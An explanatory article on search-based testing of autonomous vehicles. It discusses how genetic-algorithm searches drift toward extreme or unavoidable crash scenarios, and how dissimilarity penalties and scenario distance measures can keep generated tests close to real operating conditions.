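# Keeping generated test scenarios close to real operating conditions in search-based testing of autonomous systems

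## How does search-based testing find failures?

Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to find situations in which an autonomous system fails. The algorithm uses the results of earlier tests, usually run in simulation, to choose the next ones. The system under test can be a driving system, a drone controller or another machine that acts without a human at the controls. Each test is a scenario, a full description of one situation covering the road or site, the weather, and the other actors with their positions and speeds.

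Search-based testing is good at producing failures, but many of them lie far from the system's operating conditions because of how the search scores scenarios. Operating conditions are the situations the system meets in use and how often it meets them.

### Why road testing cannot do the job alone

Serious crashes are so rare per mile that a fleet has to drive enormous distances before its record means much statistically. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a vehicle gets through any one mile without a fatal crash with probability R, then showing that reliability with confidence C takes

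n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a single death. For the human rate and 95% confidence, n comes to 275 million miles, or about twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered roughly the smaller of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers say that very few firms have enough mileage for statistical testing. The cars are already carrying passengers while this mileage builds up, so the evidence comes late. It also gives engineers few failures to study. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or worse is 0.01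 per million miles, or about three crashes in all.

In a simulator, testers can stage the dangerous situation directly. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing close in front of the car, which nobody could responsibly arrange on a public road. The simulator computes how everything moves, sends the driving system the data its sensors would pick up, and keeps a complete record. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023), for instance, logs the position, heading, speed and acceleration of every vehicle at every time step.

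Computing time limits how many scenarios a search can test. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) needed from tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario in simulators with detailed physics and realistic sensor data. At one minute per run, a three-hour session can test 180 scenarios, so the choice of scenarios matters a good deal.

### Turning a scenario into a list

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes by itself. In an example test, a car with this system follows another at the same speed, and the lead car brakes. Three numbers describe the test: the speed of both cars, the gap between them, and how hard the lead car brakes. A test at 50 km/h with a 20 m gap and braking of 4 m/s² is written as (50, 20, 4).

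U.S. regulators use nearly the same test. In *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, both cars travel at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart, and the lead car brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g (about 3 to 5 m/s²). The car behind must not hit the one in front. The standard covers most light vehicles built from September 2029, though the law firm Sidley lists a pending rulemaking that would change both the date and the tests.

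Testers call a set of ranges like this a logical scenario, and one set of exact values from those ranges a concrete scenario. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, uses concrete scenarios. *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) reproduces two of them. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² from 12 m ahead in one, and at 2 m/s² from 40 m ahead in the other.

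The tester codes non-numeric properties as numbers, such as 0 for dry weather and 1 for rain. More detailed scenarios need longer lists. The scenarios in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) include the car under test, the points along its route, the weather and brightness, and every other object with its type, position, direction and, if it moves, speed. The tester gives each entry in the list a range of allowed values. All the combinations of these values make up the space that the algorithm searches.

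### Scoring a test

The search tries to raise a graded score, called fitness, that usually measures how badly the system behaved. The score is graded because a pass or fail result can't guide the search while every test passes. For example, a car that stops 1 m short of the lead car and one that stops 28 m short both pass, but the first test is a better starting point for finding a crash.

The simplest measure is the minimum distance. At every time step, Cheng and colleagues compute the shortest distance between the outline of the car under test and that of each other vehicle, and they keep the smallest value from the whole run. A value of zero means a collision. Testers flip the sign so that the score rises with danger.

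Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. A car doing 80 km/h behind one doing 20 km/h closes at 60 km/h, so a gap of 83 m gives a time to collision of 5 seconds. The American standard uses this value to set the starting distance for tests with a slower car ahead. In the running example, both cars start at the same speed and the time to collision is infinite until the lead car brakes, so testers again keep the lowest value of the run. Some tools use several measures. The fitness in *PAFOT* (2024) combines minimum time to collision, minimum distance, a three-second safety distance and the time it took for a violation to appear.

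Raw distance has a flaw that Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out: a small gap can be perfectly safe at low speed. Five metres is ordinary in a traffic jam and alarming at 80 km/h. They subtract the distance that would be safe at each moment, and score the run by the smallest value of

actual distance − safe distance.

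A negative result means that the car broke its safety distance, and by how much.

### One cycle of a genetic algorithm

Most of these tools search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios and produces new ones from the fittest. An example with four scenarios shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the car under test starts braking one second after the lead car does and then slows at 8 m/s².

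| Scenario | Speed of both cars (km/h) | Starting gap (m) | Lead car's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap in the run (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 3 | 27.6 |
| B | 80 | 25 | 4 | 21.0 |
| C | 60 | 12 | 6 | 1.1 |
| D | 40 | 15 | 5 | 8.5 |

All four scenarios pass. For selection, the algorithm draws scenarios in pairs and keeps the fitter of each pair as a parent. If it draws A with B and C with D, then B and C become parents. Crossover then combines them. A child that takes its speed from B and its other values from C is (80, 12, 6), and its smallest gap is 7 cm. Mutation changes a value at random. If it raises the lead car's braking from 6 to 7 m/s², the cars collide while the car under test is still travelling at 41 km/h. The fittest of the old and new scenarios form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

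Real runs differ mainly in size. For an emergency-braking test with a crossing pedestrian, Sorokin and colleagues used a population of 20 and ran the search for three hours. They spread the first scenarios evenly over the allowed ranges, and each of the three parameters had a one-in-three chance of mutating.

Random testing draws every scenario afresh from the same ranges, so the near miss in scenario C would not affect later scenarios. This makes random testing a useful baseline, provided both methods get the same number of simulations, as they did in the intersection tests of *CORTEX-AVD* (2025). In a pilot study for *EpiTESTER* (2023), a variant of the genetic algorithm was significantly better than random testing at producing collisions, and the researchers left random testing out of the main experiment. One advantage of random testing is that it can spread tests more widely, as it did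 in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), which presents a driving-test generator called CoCoMEGA, but nothing steers those tests towards severe failures.

### Why the search drifts to extremes

Write v for the speed of both cars, g for the starting gap, a for the lead car's braking, b for the braking of the car under test and r for its delay. If the car under test is still moving when the lead car stops, the smallest gap in the run is

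g − v·r + (v²/2)·(1/a − 1/b).

If the two speeds match before that, it is

g − r²·a·b / (2(b − a)).

A negative result means a collision. Shortening the starting gap by a metre lowers the result by a metre, and harder braking by the lead car lowers it in both formulas. A higher speed always lowers it in the first formula, which holds only when v(1/a − 1/b) is less than r, and has no effect in the second, which doesn't include speed. So making a scenario faster, closer or harder-braking never raises the result, and most such changes lower it, which is what the search is trying to do.

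Suppose the tester allows speeds of 10 to 80 km/h, gaps of 2 to 40 m and braking of 1 to 8 m/s². The population will gradually move towards 80 km/h, 2 m and 8 m/s², the worst case in that space. The algorithm is working correctly when this happens, because Hauer and colleagues describe the ideal search as one that ends at the worst case.

Once the search has found collisions, minimum distance no longer distinguishes between them, because they all score zero. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023), a software framework for this kind of testing, adds the speed of the car under test at the moment of minimum distance as a second fitness measure. This favours extreme scenarios even more. In the extreme scenario, the cars touch after 0.7 seconds, before the car under test has begun to brake, so it hits at its full 80 km/h and gets the highest score available.

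How strongly the search is pushed toward extreme values depends on the fitness measure and the kind of test. A fitness function based on closing speed at impact would favor a medium gap, since the cars need some room to build up a speed difference, but it would still push the lead car's braking to its limit. Timing can matter too. In the pedestrian test that Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues ran, one region of failures lay at car speeds below 30 km/h, probably because a faster car has passed before the pedestrian reaches its lane.

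### Why limits on single parameters do not help enough

Choosing tighter ranges is not enough to keep scenarios realistic, because a range limits one parameter at a time and what makes a scenario odd is usually the combination. For example, a speed of 80 km/h and a 2 m gap between cars in a queue are both common, but at 80 km/h a 2 m gap is less than a tenth of a second of travel.

Even in slow traffic, parameter ranges that each look reasonable can combine into an unrealistic scenario. For scenarios in which the lead car brakes, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) lists speeds of 3 to 30 km/h, gaps of 0.5 to 15 m and braking of 3 to 7.5 m/s². Without further constraints, these ranges allow a car to follow at 30 km/h with a gap of 0.5 m, which it would cover in 0.06 seconds.

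Raising the minimum gap to 20 m would exclude every test in a traffic jam. A rule that ties the gap to the speed would fix this one pair, but scenarios with more parameters need many more rules. A highway scenario that Hauer and colleagues describe has ten parameters and therefore 45 pairs, not counting combinations of three. Yousefizadeh and colleagues encountered the problem in their earlier tool, CoCoMEGA. It kept each attribute within a range chosen to reflect realistic conditions, but they report that many of its candidate scenarios could still be implausible as traffic or fall outside the environment in which the system operates.

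A dissimilarity penalty measures how far each generated scenario, taken as a whole, is from a reference set of recorded scenarios, usually from the nearest one. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the penalty reduces the scenario's fitness, and the reduction grows with the distance.

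## Why do failures in unrealistic tests tell engineers little?

A search with a dissimilarity penalty gives up some failures on purpose, so testers need a reason to think those failures are worth less than the ones it keeps. Calling them unrealistic is not reason enough, because people use the word for four different things:

- an invalid input, which lies outside the system's input domain altogether
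- a physically impossible scenario
- a possible scenario in which no system could have avoided the crash
- an avoidable failure in a scenario that almost never happens

The avoidable but very rare failure is the odd one out, because it shows a real defect in how the system drives.

### Invalid inputs

A function that computes square roots can reject a negative number with an error message, but a neural network that classifies animals will return the name of some animal even when given a photograph of a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) uses this example and defines a valid input as one that a person who knows the domain can confidently label. Any answer the network could give for the car would be wrong, so the failure shows only that nothing checks its inputs.

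The early studies of this problem tested image classifiers. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, ran three test generators on eight networks that classify handwritten digits or house numbers. They also trained a variational autoencoder on the same digit and house-number images. This network compresses and rebuilds images, but rebuilds them well only if they resemble its training data, so the study counted badly rebuilt images as invalid. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, ranging from under 1% for some settings to 100% for one of the generators.

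The invalid tests also inflated neuron coverage, a common measure of thoroughness that gives the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. In a network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from one generator covered 36 neurons (0.692). Adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 neurons (0.808), although none of them tested whether the network could read digits. In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly runs the code that checks inputs and reports errors. A neural network has no separate part for this, so valid and invalid inputs activate many of the same neurons. In 72% of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, the invalid tests had coverage at least as high as the valid ones.

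Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image datasets and had both people and software judge whether the resulting images were valid. Two of the 220 human assessors labelled each image. The automated validators, again built on autoencoders, rated 84% of the images valid and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time.

Even a valid image can produce a false failure. The generators start from an image with a known label, change it, and assume that the label still applies. All the house numbers in the study started as a 5, but on average people still saw a 5 in only 38% of the valid images. For one generator, Sinvad, it was 9%. People saw one of Sinvad's images as a 1, so a classifier that answered "1" would have been right.

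Searching for failures makes this worse, because an image that people can't read is also more likely to fool the classifier. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool that alters images with generative models. People judged 0.3% of a random sample of 300 of its images invalid, compared with 17.3% of the images that the classifier got wrong, which are the ones engineers look at.

Keeping the generator closer to its training data helps it produce acceptable test images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) did this by pulling the generator's internal code for each image towards the average of what it had learned. Two assessors accepted 44% of the handwritten digits (11 of 25) without this pull and 80% at the best setting. The method closely resembles the dissimilarity penalty, though the sample here is tiny.

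### Physically impossible scenarios

A generator can also make another car move in a way no real car can, and the system under test may then crash into it. Because that motion never occurs on a road, the crash isn't evidence of how the system would perform there.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how common such motion is. They compared their own generator, CARS, with three others that steer one car into the car under test. For each scenario, they counted the time steps at which the attacking car sped up or braked at more than 7 m/s², accelerated sideways at more than 3 m/s², or changed its acceleration too abruptly. On average, these made up 13% of the time steps in a scenario from SafeSim, 36% from STRIVE and 73% from Bezier-CAT, compared with 0.04% from CARS. Some of this motion is extreme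 but possible, because the limits come from UN vehicle rules and a good car on a dry road can brake harder than 7 m/s².

The simulator can also cause a failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same test in three simulators. It counts a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three, and attributes any other failure to the simulator. A failure caused by an error that all three simulators share would still be counted as a true defect.

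### Crashes that no system could avoid

The worst case in the braking example (80 km/h, a 2 m gap and braking of 8 m/s²) is physically possible. If the car behind can brake equally hard, it has to start braking within 0.09 seconds to avoid a collision. Even the best decision would almost certainly come too late, so a crash here doesn't show how well the system makes decisions. In milder cases, the speed at impact can still show how well the system limits the damage.

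Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call it a false rejection when a vehicle fails a test it could not have passed. They collected other studies' counts of who caused the crashes. Other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 crashes from the tool AV-Fuzzer, 10 of the 31 from DriveFuzz, and all 1,109 in a study that placed vehicles at random and let them drive at constant speed. These counts don't show whether the system under test could have avoided the crashes. Careful drivers often avoid crashes that someone else would have caused, so some of these may be real failures of the system.

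A better check is to put another driver in the same situation. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets the standard of a careful and competent driver. Xiao and colleagues replayed each crash with the attacking car on the same path and a model of such a driver controlling the other car's speed. If the model avoids the crash, the system should have avoided it too. The model avoided 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes, 21.1% of Bezier-CAT's and 44.8% of SafeSim's, compared with 88.7% of CARS's. The model can only brake, so a driver may have been able to avoid some of the remaining crashes by steering.

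A crash that a model driver could avoid can still depend on impossible motion. In a simplified version of CARS, the model driver avoided 45.2% of the crashes, but only a quarter of those stayed within the motion limits throughout, which leaves about 11% of all the crashes as usable evidence.

The verdict also depends on how fast the reference driver reacts. In the same example, mutation produced a collision at 80 km/h, with a 12 m gap and the lead car braking at 7 m/s². In that scenario, a car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds never comes closer than 10.9 m, while one that takes longer than about 0.74 seconds hits the lead car. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. For two cars at equal speed, its rule requires a gap of 5 m plus the distance travelled in that time, which comes to 9.4 m at 80 km/h. Under this rule, the crash from 12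 m counts as the system's failure, but the crash from 2 m does not.

Humeniuk and colleagues also compared two search objectives. The first rewarded any crash, while the second gave its main reward for a crash only if the other car had kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. With the same testing budget, the stricter search found more of these avoidable crashes on both driving controllers they tested. This suggests that testers may find fewer avoidable crashes if they search for any crash and filter out the unavoidable ones afterward.

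*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a cruder rule, which counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 m of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. Only about 31% of the crashes from the genetic-algorithm tool PAFOT met this rule. Lowering the car's target speed from 60 to 48 mph, which cut its stopping distance from 57 m to 37 m, raised the avoidable share for the generator ChatScene from 24% to 79% but left PAFOT's unchanged. So a crash that the rule counts as unavoidable may have resulted from the car driving too fast before the last two seconds.

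The broadest definition, from *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), counts a crash as avoidable if, after a reaction delay, any path would have kept the car on the road and clear of other cars. A driver might find such a path only by knowing what the attacking car would do next, so the researchers also check whether a fixed braking response would have prevented the crash.

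### Avoidable failures that hardly ever happen

If a crash passes all these checks, the system has a real defect, but engineers still don't know how often it will matter.

Engineers have this doubt about search-based testing in particular. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden in 2022. Two of them, interviewed together, said that search could turn up scenarios that are "unrealistic or have an extremely low probability of occurring". An engineer on a virtual testing platform said that very few of the tested scenarios concerned the team's perception system. A business developer at a third company wanted the search to account for relevance from the start, which is what a dissimilarity penalty is meant to do.

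Very few of the interviewees described using search-based testing, so their answers reflect expectation as much as experience. They also disagreed. One product owner thought that having too few critical scenarios was the bigger problem, and a head of architecture pointed out that scenarios absent from today's traffic may occur later.

### Should engineers start with the failures near operating conditions?

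The argument for keeping test scenarios close to real operating conditions is that engineers have limited time, the risk from a failure is its frequency times its severity, and failures near those conditions are the frequent ones.

Engineers have limited time, and someone has to inspect each failing test. Dola and colleagues warn that developers may give up on a tool that produces too many invalid tests. In Ghazal and colleagues' 60 mph tests, PAFOT produced roughly 370 crashes per run, of which about 113 were avoidable. An engineer inspecting them in random order would look at about three crashes for each one that pointed to a defect.

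Software can do some of this work. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped about 200 distinct failures per controller into about 12 patterns. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) presents a way to learn rules that predict, with an average accuracy of 83%, which inputs will cause spurious failures (those due to invalid or unrealistic inputs). Both methods reduce the work of inspecting failures, but engineers still have to repair the defects and test the repairs.

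Prioritizing by frequency is most useful early in development, while common failures remain. Two of the engineers whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that even the simplest common scenarios may fail at that stage, and that they turn to critical scenarios once the system handles most of the common ones.

Suppose one failure occurs once in a million kilometres and injures someone one time in ten, while another occurs once in ten billion kilometres and always kills someone. If we count a death as 100 injuries, the first failure causes 0.1 injuries per million kilometres and the second causes the equivalent of 0.01. The first failure is milder but carries ten times the risk, so it deserves attention first.

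Because no exact combination of speeds, gaps and positions ever recurs, engineers have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of scenarios in which the system fails for the same reason. One interviewee mentioned flying wheels and other falling objects, which cause many accidents every year although each particular case is improbable. A rare test can also expose a defect, such as slow braking, that causes trouble in common situations. Song and colleagues note that EU rules require automated vehicles to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, including some that appear in no recording, so rarity alone is not a legal reason to ignore a scenario.

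The weakest step is inferring that a scenario is common because it is close to a recording. Dissimilarity usually depends only on the nearest recording, so one similar recording is enough to keep it small. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 recordings show ordinary driving behind another car and one shows a wheel coming off a truck. A test that closely resembles the wheel recording avoids the penalty just as a test of ordinary following does, although ordinary following is about a thousand times as common in the data. The opposite error, treating a common scenario as rare, occurs when the recordings omit that scenario. Accident reports, for example, leave out dangerous situations that human drivers anticipated and avoided.

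The image studies, which address validity rather than frequency, show that judging images by their resemblance to training data can reject valid images and accept invalid ones. One of the generators that Riccio and Tonella tested redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines. The automated validators, trained on colour photographs, rated at most 1% of these valid, but people could read 61% of those on which they agreed. The validators passed all 20 of Sinvad's pizza images because the small details resembled those in their training images, but people agreed on only ten and rejected four of those as showing no real object. Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, likewise warn that simple distance measures often miss what people notice.

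A generated scenario's closeness to the recordings is a reasonable guide to how often it would occur in real operation only if the recordings are representative and the distance measure reflects the features that matter. Closeness also doesn't show whether the system could have avoided a crash. If the recordings include a crash that nobody could have prevented, the search can generate many small variations on it without penalty.

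## How is the difference between two scenarios measured?

The field has no standard distance between scenarios, and several test generators use their own. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) knew of no overview of the existing distances. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) require only that a distance is never negative, is zero between identical scenarios, and is the same in both directions.

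If every scenario consists of the same few numbers, a tester can compare scenarios directly. *Virtual Test Scenarios for ADAS* does this for automatic emergency braking, using a simple distance between the test's parameters and highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Most scenarios are harder to compare because they mix numbers, such as speeds, with categories, such as weather types, and the number of other cars may vary from one scenario to the next.

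### Adding up the differences

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* defines a heterogeneous distance for such mixtures. CoCoMEGA uses this distance to keep the tests in a search different from one another. Yousefizadeh and colleagues reused it in a later tool, CoCoMagic, to measure how far a test is from recorded scenarios.

For a numerical attribute, the formula divides the difference between the two values by the width of the allowed range, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For a categorical attribute, such as vehicle type, the difference is 0 if the values match and a fixed amount φ, at most 1, if they differ. The formula then squares these differences, adds them up and takes the square root, as in Euclidean distance.

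Suppose φ is 0.5 and the allowed ranges are 0 to 100 for brightness, 0 to 40 m for an actor's distance ahead of the car under test, and 0 to 80 km/h for the actor's speed. A generated scenario has rain, brightness 40, a car 10 m ahead at 40 km/h and a pedestrian 30 m ahead at 4 km/h. A recorded scenario has dry weather, brightness 60 and one car, 18 m ahead at 48 km/h.

Because the scenarios have different numbers of actors, the formula matches each actor in the scenario with more actors to the most similar actor in the other. The generated car matches the recorded car well, but the pedestrian must also be matched to the recorded car because it is the only actor available.

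| Comparison | Differences | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | weather 0.5, brightness 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Car with car | type 0, position 0.2, speed 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian with car | type 0.5, position 0.3, speed 0.55 | 0.64 |

The three sums add up to 0.98, so the distance is 0.99. The pedestrian accounts for about two-thirds of the total, which seems right because it is the main thing missing from the recording.

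The matching can understate differences, though, because several actors may share a counterpart. If a second car, 14 m ahead at 44 km/h, replaces the pedestrian, the distance falls to 0.59, barely above the 0.58 it would be with no second actor. Ten extra cars, each as close to the recorded one as this, would raise the distance only to 0.68, although a road with eleven cars is a very different scene from a road with one.

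When both scenarios have the same number of actors, the distance between them can depend on which scenario the comparison starts from. For example, one scenario might have cars 10 and 12 m ahead and the other cars 10 and 30 m ahead, with everything else equal. Starting from the first scenario, each car is within 2 m of its nearest counterpart, and the distance between the scenarios is 0.05. Starting from the second, the car at 30 m is 18 m from its nearest counterpart, and the distance is 0.45. Pairing the actors one to one, with a fixed penalty for any left unpaired, would solve both problems.

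The published formula also leaves out the speed and route of the car under test. It covers only the weather and other global attributes, the static objects and the other moving actors. A stationary car 10 m ahead is common when the car under test is moving at 5 km/h, but at 80 km/h the car under test could not stop in time. The formula gives both scenarios the same distance to any recording, so a tester who uses this distance to judge realism should add the speed of the car under test to the formula.

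Another difficulty is that the total distance grows with the number of actors. One car that is 0.2 away from its counterpart gives a distance of 0.2, while twenty such cars give 0.89, even though each match is equally good. One remedy is to divide by the number of actors, as *DeepQTest* (2023), a test generator based on reinforcement learning, does with its similarity score. Another is to compare only similar scenarios. *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2020) sorts highD scenarios into "buckets" by their characteristics before applying a distance.

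### Attributes that go together

The heterogeneous distance treats each attribute separately, so it does not account for the larger gaps that drivers usually leave at higher speeds. Suppose speed and gap have a correlation of 0.8 in the recordings, and the tester standardises both so that 2 means two standard deviations above the average and −2 means two below. The point (2, 2) is a fast car with a large gap, and (2, −2) is a fast car with a small one. Both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, although the second is much rarer.

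Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised attributes x and y with correlation ρ, the distance d from the mean is given by

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

For (2, 2), the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.44, so d is 2.11. For (2, −2), d² is (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so d is 6.32, three times as far. The same formula gives the distance between two scenarios if x and y are the differences between them. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, uses Mahalanobis distance as a proxy for improbability.

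The method needs a good estimate of every correlation, and 80 attributes have 3,160 of them. If there are fewer recordings than attributes, the calculation fails. The method also assumes that the recordings form a single cluster around one mean. A correlation computed over city queues and open highways together may describe neither. The method works only on numbers, so the tester has to recode categories such as vehicle type or handle them separately.

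### Comparing whole trajectories

Starting values are a poor predictor of how a scenario unfolds. Two scenarios can begin alike but diverge when one driver changes lanes, so some measures compare the actors' positions over time.

The simplest of these compares the two scenarios moment by moment, so it is sensitive to small shifts in time. If a car stops for a pedestrian in both scenarios, but a second later in one of them, the measured difference can be large. Dynamic time warping allows for such shifts by letting one moment in either scenario match several consecutive moments in the other. It keeps the moments in order and uses the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched moments. The discrete Fréchet distance works the same way but minimises the largest distance between matched moments instead of the sum.

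Warping can hide a difference that matters. Suppose one car is at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m in successive seconds, while another is at 0, 10, 10, 10, 20 and 30 m because it stops for two seconds. The alignment matches the first car's moment at 10 m with all three of the second car's, so the total distance is zero even though only one car stopped. Putze and colleagues note this problem and avoid it by including speeds and accelerations as well as positions. The stationary moments, at 0 m/s, then have to match moments at 10 m/s, so the distance is no longer zero. It also helps to limit how far the alignment may shift any moment, as CoCoMEGA does when it compares the speed of the car under test in two runs.

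Putze and colleagues use one alignment for all the actors, which preserves their positions relative to each other. If each actor were aligned separately, a pedestrian who steps out just in front of the car could match one who crosses well after it has passed, even though that difference in timing can decide whether there is a crash.

For search-based testing, the bigger drawback is that a test fixes only the starting state of the car under test. The car's path depends on the system, so a distance that includes this path can be computed only after the simulation has run. Such a distance also mixes the situation with the system's response to it. If the car brakes for no reason in ordinary traffic, its trajectory is unusual, and the test looks unrealistic because of the failure the tester wants to find. Comparing only the other actors reduces this problem, though they may also react to the car.

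The choice of trajectory distance may matter less than the choice of data it compares. For a street where a cyclist crosses from behind parked cars, Putze and colleagues generated 500 scenarios with each of four methods. They tracked how varied each set became under three distances: the Euclidean mean, dynamic time warping and the Fréchet distance. The trends were very similar apart from scale, and two other traffic situations gave consistent results. However, all three distances used the same positions, speeds and accelerations, and the experiment measured variety within the generated sets, not closeness to recordings.

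### Comparing selected or learned features

A tester can also reduce each scenario to a few features and compare only those. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses two angles, both measured when the vehicles are closest: the difference between their headings, and the direction of the other vehicle from the car under test. The first separates head-on collisions from rear-end ones, and the second shows which side of the car is hit. The comparison must account for angles wrapping around at 360°, because headings of 350° and 10° are 20° apart, not 340°.

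Javanmardi and colleagues use these features to find different kinds of collision. The angles suit that purpose because they show when tests with very different parameters end in the same kind of crash, as can happen. They would be a poor measure of realism. Running into the car ahead at 80 km/h from a 2 m gap gives the same two angles as a gentle bump in a queue, so the distance between these crashes is zero.

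A neural network can choose the features instead. An autoencoder, the kind of network behind the image validators, reduces each scenario to a short list of numbers, and the tester measures the distance between lists. This can capture patterns that nobody thought to specify, such as how several cars usually move around a junction. But the network learns to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the recordings, which may not include the detail that makes a test absurd. The image validators that accepted all 20 of Sinvad's pizza images failed in much the same way. The lists are also least reliable for scenarios unlike the training data, and the search tends to produce such scenarios. An engineer also can't easily tell why the method places two scenarios far apart.

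### From one recording to the whole reference set

The penalty depends on the distance from one generated scenario to the whole reference set. The tester can use the distance to the nearest recording, the average distance to all of them, or the average distance to the k nearest. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) compares a whole set of tests with the recordings, which is a separate task.

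The average distance from a test to all recordings is a poor measure when the recordings form clusters. Suppose half of them show traffic at 20 km/h and half at 80 km/h. A test at 20 km/h matches half the recordings and is 60 km/h away from the rest, so its average distance is 30 km/h. A test at 50 km/h matches none of them, but its average distance is also 30 km/h. If 90% of the recordings are at 20 km/h and 10% are at 80 km/h, a test at 80 km/h has an average distance of 54 km/h, while a test at 50 km/h still averages 30 km/h. A penalty based on this average would push the search away from a real but less common situation and towards one that was never recorded.

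Putze and colleagues found a similar effect when they measured variety. One of their four methods produced small groups of near-copies, with the groups very far apart. Its scenarios seemed much more varied than those of the other methods when measured by the average distance between all pairs, but measures based on each scenario's nearest neighbour revealed the near-copies.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues measure dissimilarity to the nearest recording so that a test that closely resembles one recording doesn't lose fitness for being far from the others. In CoCoMagic, each test consists of a scenario and an altered version of it, for example with a pedestrian added, and the test's dissimilarity is that of whichever version is closer to a recording. The other version can therefore be far from every recording without penalty.

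Measuring the distance to the nearest recording also identifies many of the odd combinations of values that Mahalanobis distance is meant to detect. Suppose every recorded driver keeps a one-second gap, and the tester scales speed over 10 to 80 km/h and gap over 2 to 40 m. A test at 80 km/h with a 22 m gap matches a recording almost exactly. For a test at 80 km/h with a 2 m gap, the nearest recording is a car at about 65 km/h with an 18 m gap, at a Euclidean distance of 0.47. The tester doesn't need to estimate the correlation between speed and gap, because no recordings are near the odd combination. This works only if the recordings are dense enough that ordinary combinations have close neighbours.

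A single odd recording can greatly reduce a test's distance if only the nearest recording is counted. If a sensor error adds a car at 80 km/h with a 1 m gap to the reference set, the distance of the 2 m test drops from 0.47 to 0.03. Averaging the distances to the five nearest recordings would raise it to about 0.38, since the other four are still far away.

However, a genuine rare event, such as the wheel coming off a truck, also has no close neighbours, so the k-nearest average treats it just like the sensor error. k should therefore be no larger than the smallest group of recordings that the tester wants generated scenarios to be able to resemble. The method also depends on how the tester collected the recordings. Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe a collection process that drops scenarios too similar to those already kept. After such filtering, even an everyday situation may have only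 one close recording, and a k-nearest average would wrongly make it look rare. Conversely, ten snapshots of a single strange event are close neighbours of each other, which can make the event look common.

### Choosing the weights

Every distance weights its attributes, even if the tester never sets a weight. Scaling by range is one source of these weights. With an allowed range of 10 to 80 km/h, a difference of 20 km/h counts as 0.29. If the tester raises the upper limit to 150 km/h, the same difference counts as 0.14, although the traffic hasn't changed. The penalty φ for mismatched categories also acts as a weight. If φ is 1, the difference between a car and a van counts as much as the difference between the slowest and fastest allowed speeds. The number of attributes has a similar effect. If a scenario description has six numbers for the weather and one for the gap, the distance will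 mostly measure differences in weather.

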